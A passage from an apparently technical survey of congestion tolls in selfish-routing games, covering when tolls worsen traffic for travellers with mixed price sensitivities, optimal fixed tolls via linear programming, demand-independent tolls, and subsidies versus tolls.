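We would expect this from a manager who minimizes total latency while treating the human drivers' routes as fixed. If the humans are all on the shortcut, the manager does best by sending the fleet along the long road, and total latency is 4.9. A manager who commits to a plan first and anticipates how the human drivers will respond could split the fleet between the top and bottom routes. The human drivers would then do the same, and total latency would be 4.

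### How much the harm depends on the details

A counterexample proves that the toll can make traffic worse, but not that it commonly does. In this example, the toll's effect depends on the amount of traffic. In the table, the long road has a travel time of 2.9, and half of the travellers are sensitive to the toll.

| Units of traffic | Total latency, no toll | Total latency, toll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
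| 1 | 2.00 | 1.63 | −19% |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.22 | +7% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.90 | +23% |
| 2.5 | 5.63 | 6.13 | +9% |
| 3 | 7.50 | 7.35 | −2% |

With one unit of traffic, untolled drivers crowd the shortcut, and the toll moves the sensitive half to the top and bottom routes. With three units, the top and bottom routes are so slow without a toll that moving some traffic to the long road is worthwhile. The toll does harm only at intermediate traffic levels, so a toll that helps a city at midday could make its traffic worse at rush hour.

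The bad flow may also depend on drivers being exactly indifferent between routes. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) studies how the price of anarchy depends on a stability margin in games with finitely many players. It cites an earlier finding that, in a related class of games, players at the worst equilibria are indifferent between their current choices and the optimal ones. A small disturbance could therefore dislodge such equilibria.

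The Braess example is more robust, because the toll can make traffic worse even when no traveller is indifferent between routes. With the long road at 2.9, the sensitive travellers strictly prefer it, but the insensitive ones are still indifferent between the shortcut and the other two routes. If each wide stretch takes 1.05 instead of 1, the insensitive travellers strictly prefer the shortcut, which takes 2, to the other two routes, which take 2.05. Total latency is still 4.9 with the toll and is 4.2 without it, so the toll now raises total latency by 17 per cent.

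We would need data on real road networks and their travellers to know how often such a layout occurs together with the demand and mix of drivers that make the toll worsen traffic.

### No locally computed toll is harmless on every network

Brown and Marden prove that a different toll formula cannot avoid the problem if the authority computes each toll from the road's own latency function and some travellers' sensitivities may be arbitrarily close to zero. Under these conditions, the only tolls that never increase total latency are those that never change it on any network.

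*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* instead states the theorem as follows: a locally computed toll that improves the price of anarchy over all networks must do harm on some network. This version applies to no toll if sensitivities can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the worst case then includes populations that hardly respond to the toll, so no toll improves the price of anarchy. The proof, however, establishes the stronger statement from the conference paper, and it has three steps.

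A toll that is harmless on all networks must be harmless on parallel routes, so it must have the form κ₁·ℓ + κ₂·f·ℓ', with the same limits on κ₁ and κ₂ as on parallel routes. The proof then sets aside tolls with κ₂ = 0, which change nobody's route.

The last step uses a variant of the Braess example to rule out every remaining toll. Half of the travellers have the highest possible sensitivity, S_U, and the toll gives them an altruism level α₂, where 0 < α₂ ≤ 1. The other half have a sensitivity so low that their altruism level is α₁ = α₂/8. Each wide stretch takes 1 + α₂/8, and the long road takes 2 + α₂.

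Suppose the less sensitive half takes the shortcut and the other half takes the long road, so that each narrow stretch carries one unit. A less sensitive traveller has a cost of 2 + α₂/4 on the shortcut, the top route and the bottom route, and a higher cost on the long road. A more sensitive traveller has a cost of 2 + α₂ on the long road, 2 + 9α₂/8 on the top and bottom routes, and 2 + 2α₂ on the shortcut. This is therefore a Nash flow, with a total latency of 4 + α₂.

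Without the toll, a small part of the traffic takes the shortcut and the rest splits between the top and bottom routes. Every trip takes 2 + α₂/4, so total latency is 4 + α₂/2. The toll therefore raises total latency whenever α₂ is positive. For α₂ = 1, the increase is from 4.5 to 5.

#### Why sensitivities near zero matter

The last step needs some travellers to have an altruism level only an eighth of the others'. If the authority knows that nobody's sensitivity is below some positive number, it may be able to rule out such a population by combining a large toll on travel time with an equally large κ₂, which brings everyone's altruism level close to 1. In their earlier paper on affine networks, Brown and Marden note that a toll of this kind does no harm if it is large enough and sensitivities are bounded away from zero.

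The proof uses a factor of eight for convenience, but a smaller factor is enough. If each wide stretch takes 1 + α₁ and the long road takes slightly less than 2 + α₁ + α₂, total latency is just under 4 + α₁ + α₂ with the toll and 4 + 4α₁ without it. With groups of equal size, the toll therefore increases total latency whenever α₂ is more than three times α₁.

Under a plain marginal-cost toll, altruism levels are proportional to sensitivities, so the toll makes traffic worse in this example only if one group is over three times as sensitive as the other. In the Stockholm survey, drivers on trips other than work, school and business were about five times as sensitive as commuters. The two US federal values of time differ by a factor of only 1.3, which is below the threshold.

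### When some roads are closed to some drivers

The toll can also make traffic worse for reasons other than overlapping routes. In their earlier paper, Brown and Marden describe two towns whose drivers share a destination. Half a unit of traffic comes from the northern town and one unit from the southern town. Northern drivers can take their own road, with latency 1 + f, or a shared road with latency f. Southern drivers can take the shared road or their own road, which has constant latency 1.

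Without a toll, the shared road carries one unit of traffic and everyone's trip takes 1, for a total latency of 1.5. Suppose the northern drivers respond to the marginal-cost toll with κs = 1 and the southern drivers ignore it. When the shared road carries one unit, a northern driver's travel time plus toll there is 2. All the northern drivers therefore move to their own road, where each trip takes 1.5. Southern drivers replace them on the shared road, and southern trips still take 1. Total latency rises to 1.75. The optimal total is 1.25, with all the southern drivers on their own road.

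#### The largest possible harm

In the paper on partial altruism, Brown determines how bad this effect can get on series-parallel networks when a fraction r of the traffic is selfish and the rest is fully altruistic. Each group may have access to only some of the routes.

The bound depends on how steep the latency functions are. Let γ be the highest ratio of marginal cost to latency, (ℓ + f·ℓ')/ℓ, that any road can reach. The perversity index is then exactly

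1 + (γ − 1)·min(r, 1 − r).

The index is 1 when everyone is selfish or everyone is altruistic, and it peaks at (1 + γ)/2 when the two groups are equal in size. For polynomials of degree p with nonnegative coefficients, γ is p + 1, so the peak is 1 + p/2.

| Degree p | Worst harm from half altruists | Price of anarchy, all selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.90 |
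| 4 | 3 | 2.15 |

Making half of the drivers altruistic can therefore raise total latency by a larger factor than selfish routing ever does. With affine latencies, this holds whenever the altruists' share is between one third and two thirds. The range widens as p grows, and it includes any given mix of the two groups if the latency functions are steep enough.

Brown's proof uses a 2019 result by Shreyas Sekar and colleagues that the total travel time of selfish drivers on these networks does not rise when other drivers become altruistic. All the harm therefore falls on the altruists. An altruist's travel time is at most the marginal cost of their route, and no other route open to them has a lower marginal cost. One of the routes open to them takes no longer than the drivers' travel time in the all-selfish flow, so its marginal cost is at most γ times that time. This gives the bound for a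 selfish majority. A separate argument covers a selfish minority, which is too small to displace many altruists from good routes.

Three parallel roads are enough to reach the bound. Hill and Brown give a version with two units of traffic, in which the roads have latencies f^d, 1 and 1 + d. Half of the drivers are not allowed to use the road with latency 1.

If everyone is selfish, the restricted half of the drivers uses the congestible road and the others use the road with a constant latency of 1. Every trip takes 1, so total latency is 2. If the restricted drivers become altruists, the marginal cost of the congestible road is 1 + d for them, the same as that of the slow road, so they may move to the slow road. The selfish drivers then switch to the congestible road, where their trips still take 1. Total latency becomes 2 + d, so for d = 1 it rises from 2 to 3. If the slow road takes slightly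 less than 1 + d, the altruists strictly prefer it.

#### When altruists are sure to help

Hill and Brown prove that more altruists never raise total latency in series-parallel networks whose latency functions are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, provided that every driver can use every route and the routes include every path from origin to destination.

The proof is similar to the one for parallel roads. When a few altruists become selfish, traffic shifts from the altruists' routes to the selfish drivers' routes. The altruists' routes have marginal costs no higher than those of the selfish drivers' routes, so the shift cannot reduce total latency.

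The two papers are compatible because Brown's worst case violates the condition on access. If the altruists in the three-road example could use the road that always takes 1, they would, and total latency would stay at 2.

The other condition explains the role of the one-way shortcut in the Braess example. Since the shortcut takes no time, we can merge its two ends into a single junction, which makes the network series-parallel. Drivers choose between a narrow and a wide stretch before the junction and again after it, and the long road runs parallel to both stages. The original network lacks only the route over both wide stretches, because a driver would have to go the wrong way along the shortcut.

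If the shortcut were open in both directions, altruists could take the two wide stretches, with a travel time of 2, without delaying anyone. With half of the drivers altruistic and half selfish, everyone's trip would take 2, so total latency would be 4, the same as without altruists.

Applied to tolls, Hill and Brown's theorem covers a population in which some drivers ignore the toll and the rest weigh it correctly. It does not yet cover travellers with a range of price sensitivities, because Hill and Brown leave intermediate levels of altruism for future work.

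### A selfish minority can keep traffic far from the optimum

Even when altruists or toll payers do no harm, they may be unable to bring traffic near the optimum. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) proves that the price of anarchy is unbounded if any fixed share of the traffic is selfish, however the remaining drivers behave. Chen and colleagues' unbounded price of anarchy for mixed populations rests on this theorem, which is also why they limited their bounds for mixed altruism levels to parallel roads.

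The construction is easiest to follow with several origins and destinations. A main road passes through k towns, with one congestible stretch in each. A quarter of all traffic travels the whole road, and the rest is local, divided equally among the towns. Local drivers can use their town's stretch of the main road or a bypass that always takes one unit of time.

Each stretch takes no time when it carries only the through traffic. Its travel time rises linearly as local drivers join, reaching 1 when the whole local group is on it. If all local drivers took the bypass, total latency would be 3/4, so the optimal total latency is at most 3/4.

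Selfish local drivers always use the main road, because it is never slower than the bypass. Suppose half of all traffic is altruistic, or under the control of a benevolent planner. Even if that half consists entirely of local drivers, a third of the local traffic is still selfish. The stretches of the main road therefore take at least 1/3 each on average, and the whole road takes at least k/3. Through traffic alone then contributes at least k/12 to total latency, which makes the total at least k/9 times the optimum. With 90 towns, the ratio is at least 10.

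Bonifaci and colleagues obtain the same result for a single origin and destination by joining the towns to a common start and end. The connecting roads slow down so much when overused that roughly the intended amount of traffic enters each part of the network.

In the example with several towns, the altruists reduce total latency. Without them, it would be (k + 3)/4, about three times as high for large k. A toll can therefore improve traffic even when the price of anarchy is unbounded. But if a fixed share of drivers ignores tolls, no toll on the others can guarantee a bounded ratio of total latency to the optimum on every network, even if the authority knows the network perfectly.

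The ratio can grow without limit only if the network does too. Bonifaci and colleagues show that on a network of given size, a planner who controls a given share of the traffic can keep the ratio bounded by sending that share along the slowest routes of the optimal flow. Their examples also need delays that rise more steeply with traffic as k increases, because each town's local group gets smaller but still adds a full unit of time to its stretch.

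### The toll with the best worst case can do the most harm

An authority that wants to keep traffic close to the optimum may have to accept some risk of making it worse, even if all travellers are equally sensitive to price. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* considers populations whose shared sensitivity lies somewhere in a known range, on networks of any shape with polynomial latency functions of limited degree. Among tolls of the form κ₁·ℓ + κ₂·f·ℓ' with a cap on both coefficients, the one with the lowest price of anarchy has a perversity index equal to that price of anarchy. This is the highest index the toll could have, since the index can never exceed the price of anarchy.

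As with the geometric-mean toll, the best compromise makes the worst case equally bad at both ends of the sensitivity range. At the upper end, where the toll is too strong, the worst network is one on which untolled traffic is already optimal, so the toll causes all of the excess over the optimum.

A plain marginal-cost toll (κ₁ = 0) has the same trade-off. The table is for affine latencies and a uniform population with a sensitivity between 1/2 and 2.

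| Toll scale κ | Worst ratio to the optimum | Worst ratio to no toll |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.164 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.118 | 1.029 |
| 0.886 | 1.084 | 1.084 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Up to a toll scale of κ = 0.5, the toll is never too strong for any traveller in the sensitivity range, so it does no harm to a uniform population. Between 0.5 and 0.886, raising κ improves the worst-case guarantee but increases the possible harm. Beyond 0.886, raising it makes both worse. An authority willing to risk a 3 per cent increase in total latency could choose κ = 0.7, which lowers the worst-case excess over the optimum from 16 to 12 per cent.

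## Tolls that restore the optimal flow despite mixed sensitivities

An authority that sets each road's toll using only that road's latency function has to weigh a better guarantee against possible harm. One that also knows the network, the demand and the mix of sensitivities can avoid this trade-off by setting fixed tolls under which travellers still settle into the optimal flow, despite their different sensitivities.

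On Pigou's roads, such a toll is easy to find. Suppose three quarters of the travellers have price sensitivity s = 1/2 and the rest have s = 2. The marginal-cost toll f led to a total latency of 0.78 for this population. With a fixed toll of 1 on the narrow road, the less sensitive travellers face a cost of f + 1/2 there, so they use it until f = 1/2. The others would face f + 2, so they take the wide road, and the resulting flow is optimal.

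### One fixed toll per road

Cole and colleagues proved that tolls that restore the optimal flow exist on every network with one origin and one destination, for any mix of positive sensitivities. The latency functions need only be continuous and nondecreasing in flow.

The sensitivities must be positive because tolls cannot influence travellers who ignore them. If 60 per cent of the travellers on Pigou's roads have s = 0, no toll can bring the flow on the narrow road below 0.6.

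The flow is optimal if the right number of people prefer each road, even if they do not all perceive the marginal cost ℓ + f·ℓ'. The theorem does not follow from marginal-cost pricing, because that argument needs every traveller to perceive this cost, and a single toll can achieve this for only one sensitivity. In the example above, the marginal cost of the narrow road is 1. The toll is twice the marginal-cost toll, so the less sensitive group perceives a cost of exactly 1, but the other group perceives 2.5.

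#### The fixed-point argument

The proof starts from an obvious way to correct a bad toll: raise it where there is too much traffic and lower it where there is too little. If a road has toll τ, flow f under the current tolls and flow o in the optimal flow, its new toll is

τ + f/o − 1,

except that no toll may fall below zero or rise above a large cap T.

When latencies rise strictly with flow and there are finitely many sensitivities, the traffic on each road changes continuously with the tolls. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule then leaves at least one set of tolls unchanged. If those tolls give every road its optimal flow, they are the tolls we want. But a toll could also stay unchanged because the rule cannot raise it above T on an overused road or lower it below zero on an underused one.

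Most of the proof rules this out. Suppose a road is overused at toll T, and a line across the network cuts this road and separates the origin from the destination. At least as much traffic has to cross the line in the optimal flow as in the tolled one, so the line must also cut an underused road, whose toll is zero. Cole and colleagues repeat this step with neighbouring lines to find a chain of free roads that leads past the overused one. The tolls on this detour, including those on the links between the free roads, total at most two thirds of T.

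If T is large enough, travel time hardly matters next to the tolls, and even the least price-sensitive travellers choose a route that is nearly the cheapest. They would not pay T when a cheaper detour exists, so no toll can be stuck at T. The required T is inversely proportional to the lowest sensitivity.

Cole and colleagues then extend the result to other latency functions and to infinitely many sensitivities by approximation. The argument shows that the tolls exist but gives no efficient way to find them.

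### Finding the tolls by linear programming

Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, removed both limitations with a proof that covers any number of origins and destinations and yields the tolls. *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, published the same year, independently extended the theorem to many origins and destinations.

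The idea is to treat the optimal flow on each road as a limit on the room available there. We hold all travel times at their values in the optimal flow and ask which travellers should get the room on the quick roads. A minute is worth 1/s units of money to a traveller with sensitivity s. The problem is therefore to assign travellers to routes so that the total money value of their travel time,

Σ (travel time)/s, summed over all travellers,

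is as small as possible, while everyone reaches their destination and no road exceeds its limit. This is a linear program, because both the total and the limits are linear in the number of travellers of each type on each route.

Every linear program has a dual, which puts a price on each limit. The price is how much the total would fall per unit increase in the limit, and it is zero for a road whose flow is below its limit. At the solution, each traveller takes a route that minimises the money value of their travel time plus the prices along the route, so if the authority charges these prices as tolls, nobody wants to switch.

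We must still check that the roads are exactly full, since otherwise the travel times would differ from those we assumed. Suppose latencies rise with flow and some road is not full. Then this assignment carries the same trips with less traffic on that road and no more on any other, so its total latency is below the minimum, which is impossible.

#### A case with three roads

In the earlier example of three parallel roads with latencies f, f + 1/2 and 1, the optimal flow puts 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the traffic on the roads, with travel times of 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Suppose 60 per cent of the travellers have s = 1/2 and 40 per cent have s = 3/2. A unit of time is then worth 2 to the first group and 2/3 to the second.

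The linear program assigns only travellers from the first group, whose time is worth more, to the quickest road. The rest of that group, a tenth of the total population, shares the middle road with part of the second group. The remaining travellers in the second group take the slow road.

- **Slow road:** extra room here would help nobody, so the toll is 0.
- **Middle road:** extra room would let someone from the second group move over from the slow road. This saves 1/4 of a unit of time, worth 1/6, so the toll is 1/6.
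- **Quick road:** extra room would let someone from the first group leave the middle road, which saves 1/4 of a unit of time, worth 1/2. The place that person leaves is worth another 1/6, so the toll is 2/3.

We can check that nobody wants to switch:

| | Travel time | Toll | Cost if s = 1/2 | Cost if s = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick road | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Middle road | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
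| Slow road | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No scaling of the marginal-cost tolls can produce the optimal flow. At that flow, the marginal-cost tolls on the quick and middle roads are 1/2 and 1/4, a ratio of two to one, but this population requires four to one. The loss is small here, however, with a total latency of 0.691 at a toll scale of 1, compared with the optimal 0.6875.

*Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players* (Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer, 2014) gives a method for parallel roads that needs no linear program. It starts at the slowest road in use and moves towards the quickest. At each step, it divides the difference in travel time by the lowest sensitivity among travellers on the slower roads, and adds the result to the previous road's toll. This gives the same tolls of 1/6 and 2/3, and no tolls that induce the same flow can be lower on any road.

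If the authority may toll only some roads, or faces a cap on each toll, finding the best tolls for mixed sensitivities becomes NP-hard. Jelinek and colleagues prove this even for affine latencies and a single origin and destination.

#### Which flows tolls can enforce, and at what price

Cole and colleagues had also used a linear program, but theirs required the authority to know in advance which type of traveller uses which road in the optimal flow. The optimal flow alone does not determine this. In the three-road case, it puts a quarter of the traffic on the middle road without specifying which travellers those are. The program of Fleischer and colleagues computes the assignment.

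Fleischer and colleagues show that tolls can enforce any traffic pattern, not just those that minimise total latency, as long as no road's flow could be reduced without increasing another's.

The tolls may be large. Fleischer and colleagues' general bound on the tolls does not depend on the number of travellers, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For networks with one origin and one destination, a later result by Fleischer, cited by Jelinek and colleagues, limits the tolls to a multiple of the longest travel time in the optimal flow.

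Even with moderate tolls, travellers' combined burden of time and tolls can be much larger than their travel time alone. When the narrow road in Pigou's example has latency f¹⁰, the optimal total latency is 0.28. To enforce this optimum on travellers with s = 1, the toll must make the narrow road as unattractive as the wide one, so each traveller's latency plus toll is 1, about three and a half times the average travel time. Cole and colleagues prove that optimal tolls can keep this burden within a constant factor of the travel time on every network only if travellers' sensitivities have no upper limit.

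In *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Selfish Users with Elastic Demands*, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos extend the existence theorem to travellers who may stay at home when the trip costs too much. They show that there are tolls that minimize total latency for the number of people who travel. This total does not include what the others lose by staying at home.

#### Whether every equilibrium is optimal

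A toll that allows an optimal Nash flow is less useful if traffic could also settle into a worse one. Jelinek and colleagues call a toll weakly optimal if at least one of its Nash flows is optimal, and strongly optimal if all of them are.

Fixed tolls have the advantage that the part of a traveller's cost that depends on traffic, ℓ, is the same for everyone, so a convex potential function exists for any finite mix of sensitivities. Cole and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that all Nash flows under given fixed tolls have the same travel time on each road. If latencies strictly increase with flow, the traffic on each road is also the same, so a weakly optimal toll is strongly optimal. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos reach the same conclusion for elastic demand.

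Cole and colleagues state the conclusion for all latency functions, but it can fail when travel times are constant. Suppose two roads always take times 1/2 and 1, and everyone has s = 1. With a toll of 1/2 on the quicker road, travellers are indifferent between the roads, so the optimal flow is a Nash flow, but so is the flow in which everyone takes the slower road. A lower toll on the quicker road makes the optimal flow the only Nash flow.

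For infinitely many sensitivities, Cole and colleagues knew of a uniqueness result only for parallel roads. They suspected that one holds for all networks.

### When the authority's information is wrong

To compute these tolls, the authority must know the network's layout, every latency function, the demand for each trip and the mix of sensitivities. An error in any of these can make the tolls wrong.

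#### Demand

A fixed toll that is right for heavy traffic can make trips longer in light traffic. Suppose a planner expects two units of traffic on the Braess network, without the long road, and fixes the marginal-cost toll for that demand, which is 1 on each narrow stretch. If only half a unit arrives, the tolls keep everyone off the shortcut, and each trip takes 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. Without tolls, everyone would use the shortcut and each trip would take 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give this example with an expected demand of one unit, but the correct toll for that demand is 1/2, which would do no harm when half a unit arrives.

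Some fixed tolls produce the optimal flow at every level of demand. If everyone has s = 1, a toll of 1/2 on the narrow road does this in Pigou's network. With less than half a unit of traffic, everyone still takes the narrow road, and with more, the toll keeps the flow there at 1/2. A toll of 1/2 on the shortcut also produces the optimal flow at every level of demand in the Braess network.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such demand-independent tolls exist on every network whose latency functions have the form a·f^d + b with a common exponent d. The marginal cost is then (d + 1)·a·f^d + b. Dividing by d + 1, which does not change anyone's ranking of routes, gives

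a·f^d + b/(d + 1) = ℓ(f) − b·d/(d + 1).

The authority can therefore produce the optimal flow at any demand by paying travellers a fixed share, d/(d + 1), of the time each road takes when empty. It can often avoid paying by adding tolls that raise the cost of all routes for the same trip equally. On Pigou's roads, this turns a payment of 1/2 on the wide road into a toll of 1/2 on the narrow one. If drivers can never return to a junction they have left, the authority can always use tolls alone. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also describe a network with a two-way link in which at least one road needs a payment.

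The common exponent is essential. For any well-behaved latency function of a different form, there are two parallel roads, one slower than the other by a constant, for which no demand-independent toll restores the optimal flow.

The theorem also assumes that all travellers are equally sensitive, and without this assumption it fails on Pigou's roads. Suppose half the travellers have s = 1/2 and the rest have s = 3/2. With two units of traffic, the less sensitive half alone would overfill the narrow road, so the toll must be 1 to hold the road's flow at 1/2. With three quarters of a unit, some of the more sensitive travellers should use the narrow road too, which requires a toll of 1/3, so no fixed toll is right in both cases.

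#### The network

Brown and Marden prove in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games* that no fixed toll computed from a road's latency function alone is optimal on every network, even if everyone has s = 1.

Suppose drivers choose between a road with latency f and one that always takes 1, and there is enough traffic for both. The toll on the first road must then exceed the toll on the second by 1/2. If two roads with latency f in a row replace the first road, each takes 1/4 in the optimal flow, so the sum of their tolls must also exceed the toll on the constant road by 1/2. Since identical roads have identical tolls, both conditions can hold only if the roads with latency f have no toll and the constant road has a toll of −1/2.

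Brown and Marden allow only tolls, not payments. The payment of −1/2 is the one that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found for affine latencies. An authority that can pay travellers can therefore use locally computed fixed amounts, as long as all roads have the same exponent and all travellers have the same known sensitivity.

#### The sensitivities

Uncertainty about sensitivities also hurts fixed tolls more than tolls that vary with flow. On Pigou's roads with a fixed toll τ and a uniform population, the flow on the narrow road is 1 − sτ, and total latency is

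1 − sτ·(1 − sτ).

Total latency is lowest at sτ = 1/2 and rises symmetrically on either side. If s lies between S_L and S_U, the best fixed toll gives the same total latency at both extremes, so τ = 1/(S_L + S_U). For sensitivities between 1/2 and 2, this toll is 0.4 and the worst total latency is 0.84. The geometric-mean toll, which varies with the flow, keeps total latency to at most 0.78. It falls as travellers leave the narrow road, which limits the overreaction of a sensitive population.

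Brown and Marden prove that this is the general pattern on parallel affine roads that all carry traffic without tolls. Writing q = S_L/S_U, the price of anarchy for fixed tolls is at least

(4/3)·[1 − q/(1 + q)²],

even if the authority designs them for the particular network. When the highest sensitivity is ten times the lowest, this is 1.22, compared with 1.09 for the geometric-mean toll, which requires no knowledge of the network.

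### Very large locally computed tolls

Another way to deal with unknown sensitivities is to make the tolls so large that travel time hardly affects anyone's choice. Brown and Marden propose charging

κ·(ℓ + f·ℓ')

on every road. This is the toll with κ₁ = κ₂ = κ from the extended identity, so a traveller's altruism level is

α = κs/(1 + κs).

As κ grows, α tends to 1 for every positive s:

| κ | α if s = 0.1 | α if s = 1 |
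|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

When the toll far outweighs all other costs, travellers choose the route with the lowest toll, even if they differ in price sensitivity. Because the toll is proportional to marginal cost, that route also has the lowest marginal cost.

Brown and Marden prove that on any given network with convex latencies, the worst ratio of total latency to the optimum tends to 1 as κ grows, if sensitivities have a positive lower bound. The authority doesn't need to know the network's layout, the demand or the mix of sensitivities.

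The κ required depends on the network. For uniform populations, the earlier bound of 1/α holds on every network, so κ = 100 guarantees a ratio of at most 1.1 if s is at least 0.1. The theorem gives no such bound for mixed populations, and if sensitivities can be arbitrarily close to zero, the impossibility theorem for locally computed tolls still applies however large κ is.

#### Tolls under a cap

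For parallel affine roads that all carry traffic without tolls, Brown and Marden also find the best locally computed toll under a cap. It has the form k₁·a·f + k₂·b, where k₁ is as high as the cap allows and b is the road's travel time when empty. Adding the k₂·b term helps only when k₁ exceeds the geometric-mean scale 1/√(S_L·S_U). The table is for sensitivities between 0.1 and 1.

| k₁ | k₂ | Worst ratio to the optimum |
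|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.223 |
| 3.16 | 0 | 1.090 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.028 |
| 100 | 47 | 1.001 |

The guarantee improves with every increase in the cap but never reaches 1. Most of the improvement comes at low caps, and raising the cap from 10 to 100 improves the guarantee by less than 3 percentage points.

Tolls soon become unaffordable as κ grows. Suppose travellers value an hour at between $10 and $100, which corresponds to sensitivities between 1 and 0.1 if the unit of money is $10. With κ = 10, the toll κ·(ℓ + f·ℓ') for an hour on a road that traffic never slows is $100. With κ = 100, it is $1,000. Brown and Marden acknowledge that such charges may be politically impossible and that people might stop travelling. The model excludes the possibility that people stop travelling, because it fixes the number of trips.

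### Different tolls for different people

The authority could instead charge each traveller a personal toll of f·ℓ'/s. The traveller weights the toll by s and so perceives it as f·ℓ'. Everyone then behaves as a full altruist, and the original theorem applies on any network, without large tolls or knowledge of demand.

With personal tolls, a driver who values an hour at $100 pays ten times as much for the same delay as one who values it at $10. Cole and colleagues objected that the authority would have to know each driver's sensitivity. Asking drivers would not help, because they could lower their tolls by claiming to be more price-sensitive than they are.

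Pricing by group is less demanding because the authority needs only a visible characteristic that separates people with high sensitivities from people with low ones. Suppose sensitivities range from 0.1 to 1 and the authority can tell whether a traveller is above or below 0.32. The highest sensitivity in each group is about 3.2 times the lowest. If each group pays a marginal-cost toll at its own geometric-mean scale, everyone's effective altruism lies between 0.56 and 1.78.

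The bound for parallel affine roads in full use depends only on this range. It falls from 1.09 with one toll for everyone to 1.026 with two groups, and would fall to 1.012 with three groups of equal ratio. Even a rough division therefore removes most of the worst-case loss, but only if the characteristic used to divide travellers separates their sensitivities. If it is unrelated to them, each group is as mixed as the whole population.

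### What better information is worth

An authority with a limited research budget must choose between studying its roads and studying its travellers. *Value of Information in Incentive Design*, by Ferguson, Brown and Marden, compares these options for a pair of affine roads with marginal-cost tolls, which the authority scales using the information it has. The table gives the guaranteed ratio to the optimum when the highest sensitivity is ten times the lowest.

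| Known about sensitivities | Roads unknown | Roads known |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they are positive | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Lowest and highest | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Lowest, highest and average | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Full distribution | 1.14 | 1 |

Without limits on sensitivities, knowing the roads guarantees nothing, because for any toll the population might be one that overreacts. Once the authority knows the limits, studying the roads helps more than learning the average sensitivity, since it lowers the guarantee from 1.18 to 1.09 rather than to 1.14. An authority that knows the roads can tell when a toll at the geometric-mean scale would lead the least sensitive population to leave the slower road empty, and in that case it charges nothing.

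If the toll designer doesn't know the road network, knowing the full distribution of price sensitivities helps no more than knowing the average. The worst populations contain only travellers with the lowest or highest sensitivity, and the average determines the share of each.

The ratio of 1 in the last cell depends on having only two roads, which lets the authority find the pivotal traveller and set κ to the reciprocal of that traveller's sensitivity. With three roads, as in the case above, a marginal-cost toll may not restore the optimal flow even with full information, and the authority then needs the tolls from the linear program. Ferguson and colleagues note that their figures are lower limits on the possible inefficiency in larger classes of networks.

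### Subsidies against tolls

When the authority caps tolls and payments, the advantage of payments for a uniform population extends beyond affine roads. Ferguson, Brown and Marden, in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, start from the fact that multiplying all of a traveller's costs by the same positive number λ does not change their choice of route. If everyone has s = 1, a toll τ therefore has the same effect as

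λτ − (1 − λ)·ℓ.

If λ is small enough, this is a payment on every road. Suppose the authority limits each toll or payment to a fraction of the road's travel time. Multiplying by one minus that fraction turns any permitted toll into a permitted payment, so on any network the best subsidy is at least as good as the best toll. For affine latencies and a limit of one quarter, the price of anarchy is 1.125 with subsidies and 1.164 with tolls.

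When sensitivities differ, λ does matter. Starting from the marginal-cost toll, a traveller's altruism level becomes

α = λs/(1 − s + λs).

| λ | α if s = 0.5 | α if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (subsidy on affine roads) | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1 (marginal-cost toll) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.003 |

Subsidies and very large tolls are opposite ends of one scale. Moving from large tolls towards subsidies saves money but makes travellers' behaviour differ more.

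Ferguson and colleagues prove that if a toll and a subsidy have equally good guarantees for a uniform population, the subsidy's guarantee is never better than the toll's once sensitivities differ, and it is worse in many common classes of networks. If tolls can be arbitrarily large, they can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as the authority likes, but no locally computed subsidy can do so for mixed sensitivities.

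In one example, two groups of equal size start from different places and share a destination. Without incentives, total latency is 1.465 times the optimum. Either a marginal-cost toll or a subsidy worth up to two thirds of the travel time would produce the optimal flow if everyone had sensitivity s = 1. If one group has s = 2 and the other s = 1/2, total latency is 1.04 times the optimum with the toll and 1.32 times with the subsidy. On roads with constant travel times, the subsidy is worth more to the group with s = 2 than the time the trip takes, so they prefer slower roads of this kind to quicker ones.

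## Which optimum is meant, minutes or money

Total latency counts every traveller's minutes alike. Transport economists usually weight each minute by the traveller's value of time, v, the reciprocal of the price sensitivity s. The objective is then the money cost of travel time,

C = Σ v·(travel time), summed over all travellers.

If all travellers have the same value of time v, the total money cost of travel time, C, is v times total latency, so the same flow minimises both. If values of time differ, the two optimal flows can differ, and so can the tolls that produce them.

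The argument for measuring the optimum in money is that travellers could gain by trading places. Suppose a traveller with v = 3 is on a slow road and one with v = 1 is on a quick road. If they swap, total latency stays the same, but the first traveller gains three times as much, in money, as the second loses. The first could compensate the second and still be better off. However, nobody has to pay this compensation, which is the argument against using money.

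In *User Heterogeneity and Bi-criteria System Optimum*, Guo and Yang (2009) regard both objectives as useful. They consider money the better measure of what travellers lose, while total travel time roughly determines how much exhaust vehicles emit.

### A toll that is the same for everyone

Let V be the summed value of time of the travellers on a road. If half a unit of traffic has v = 3, for example, V is 1.5. The road contributes V·ℓ(f) to C, and extra traffic with value of time v raises this at the rate

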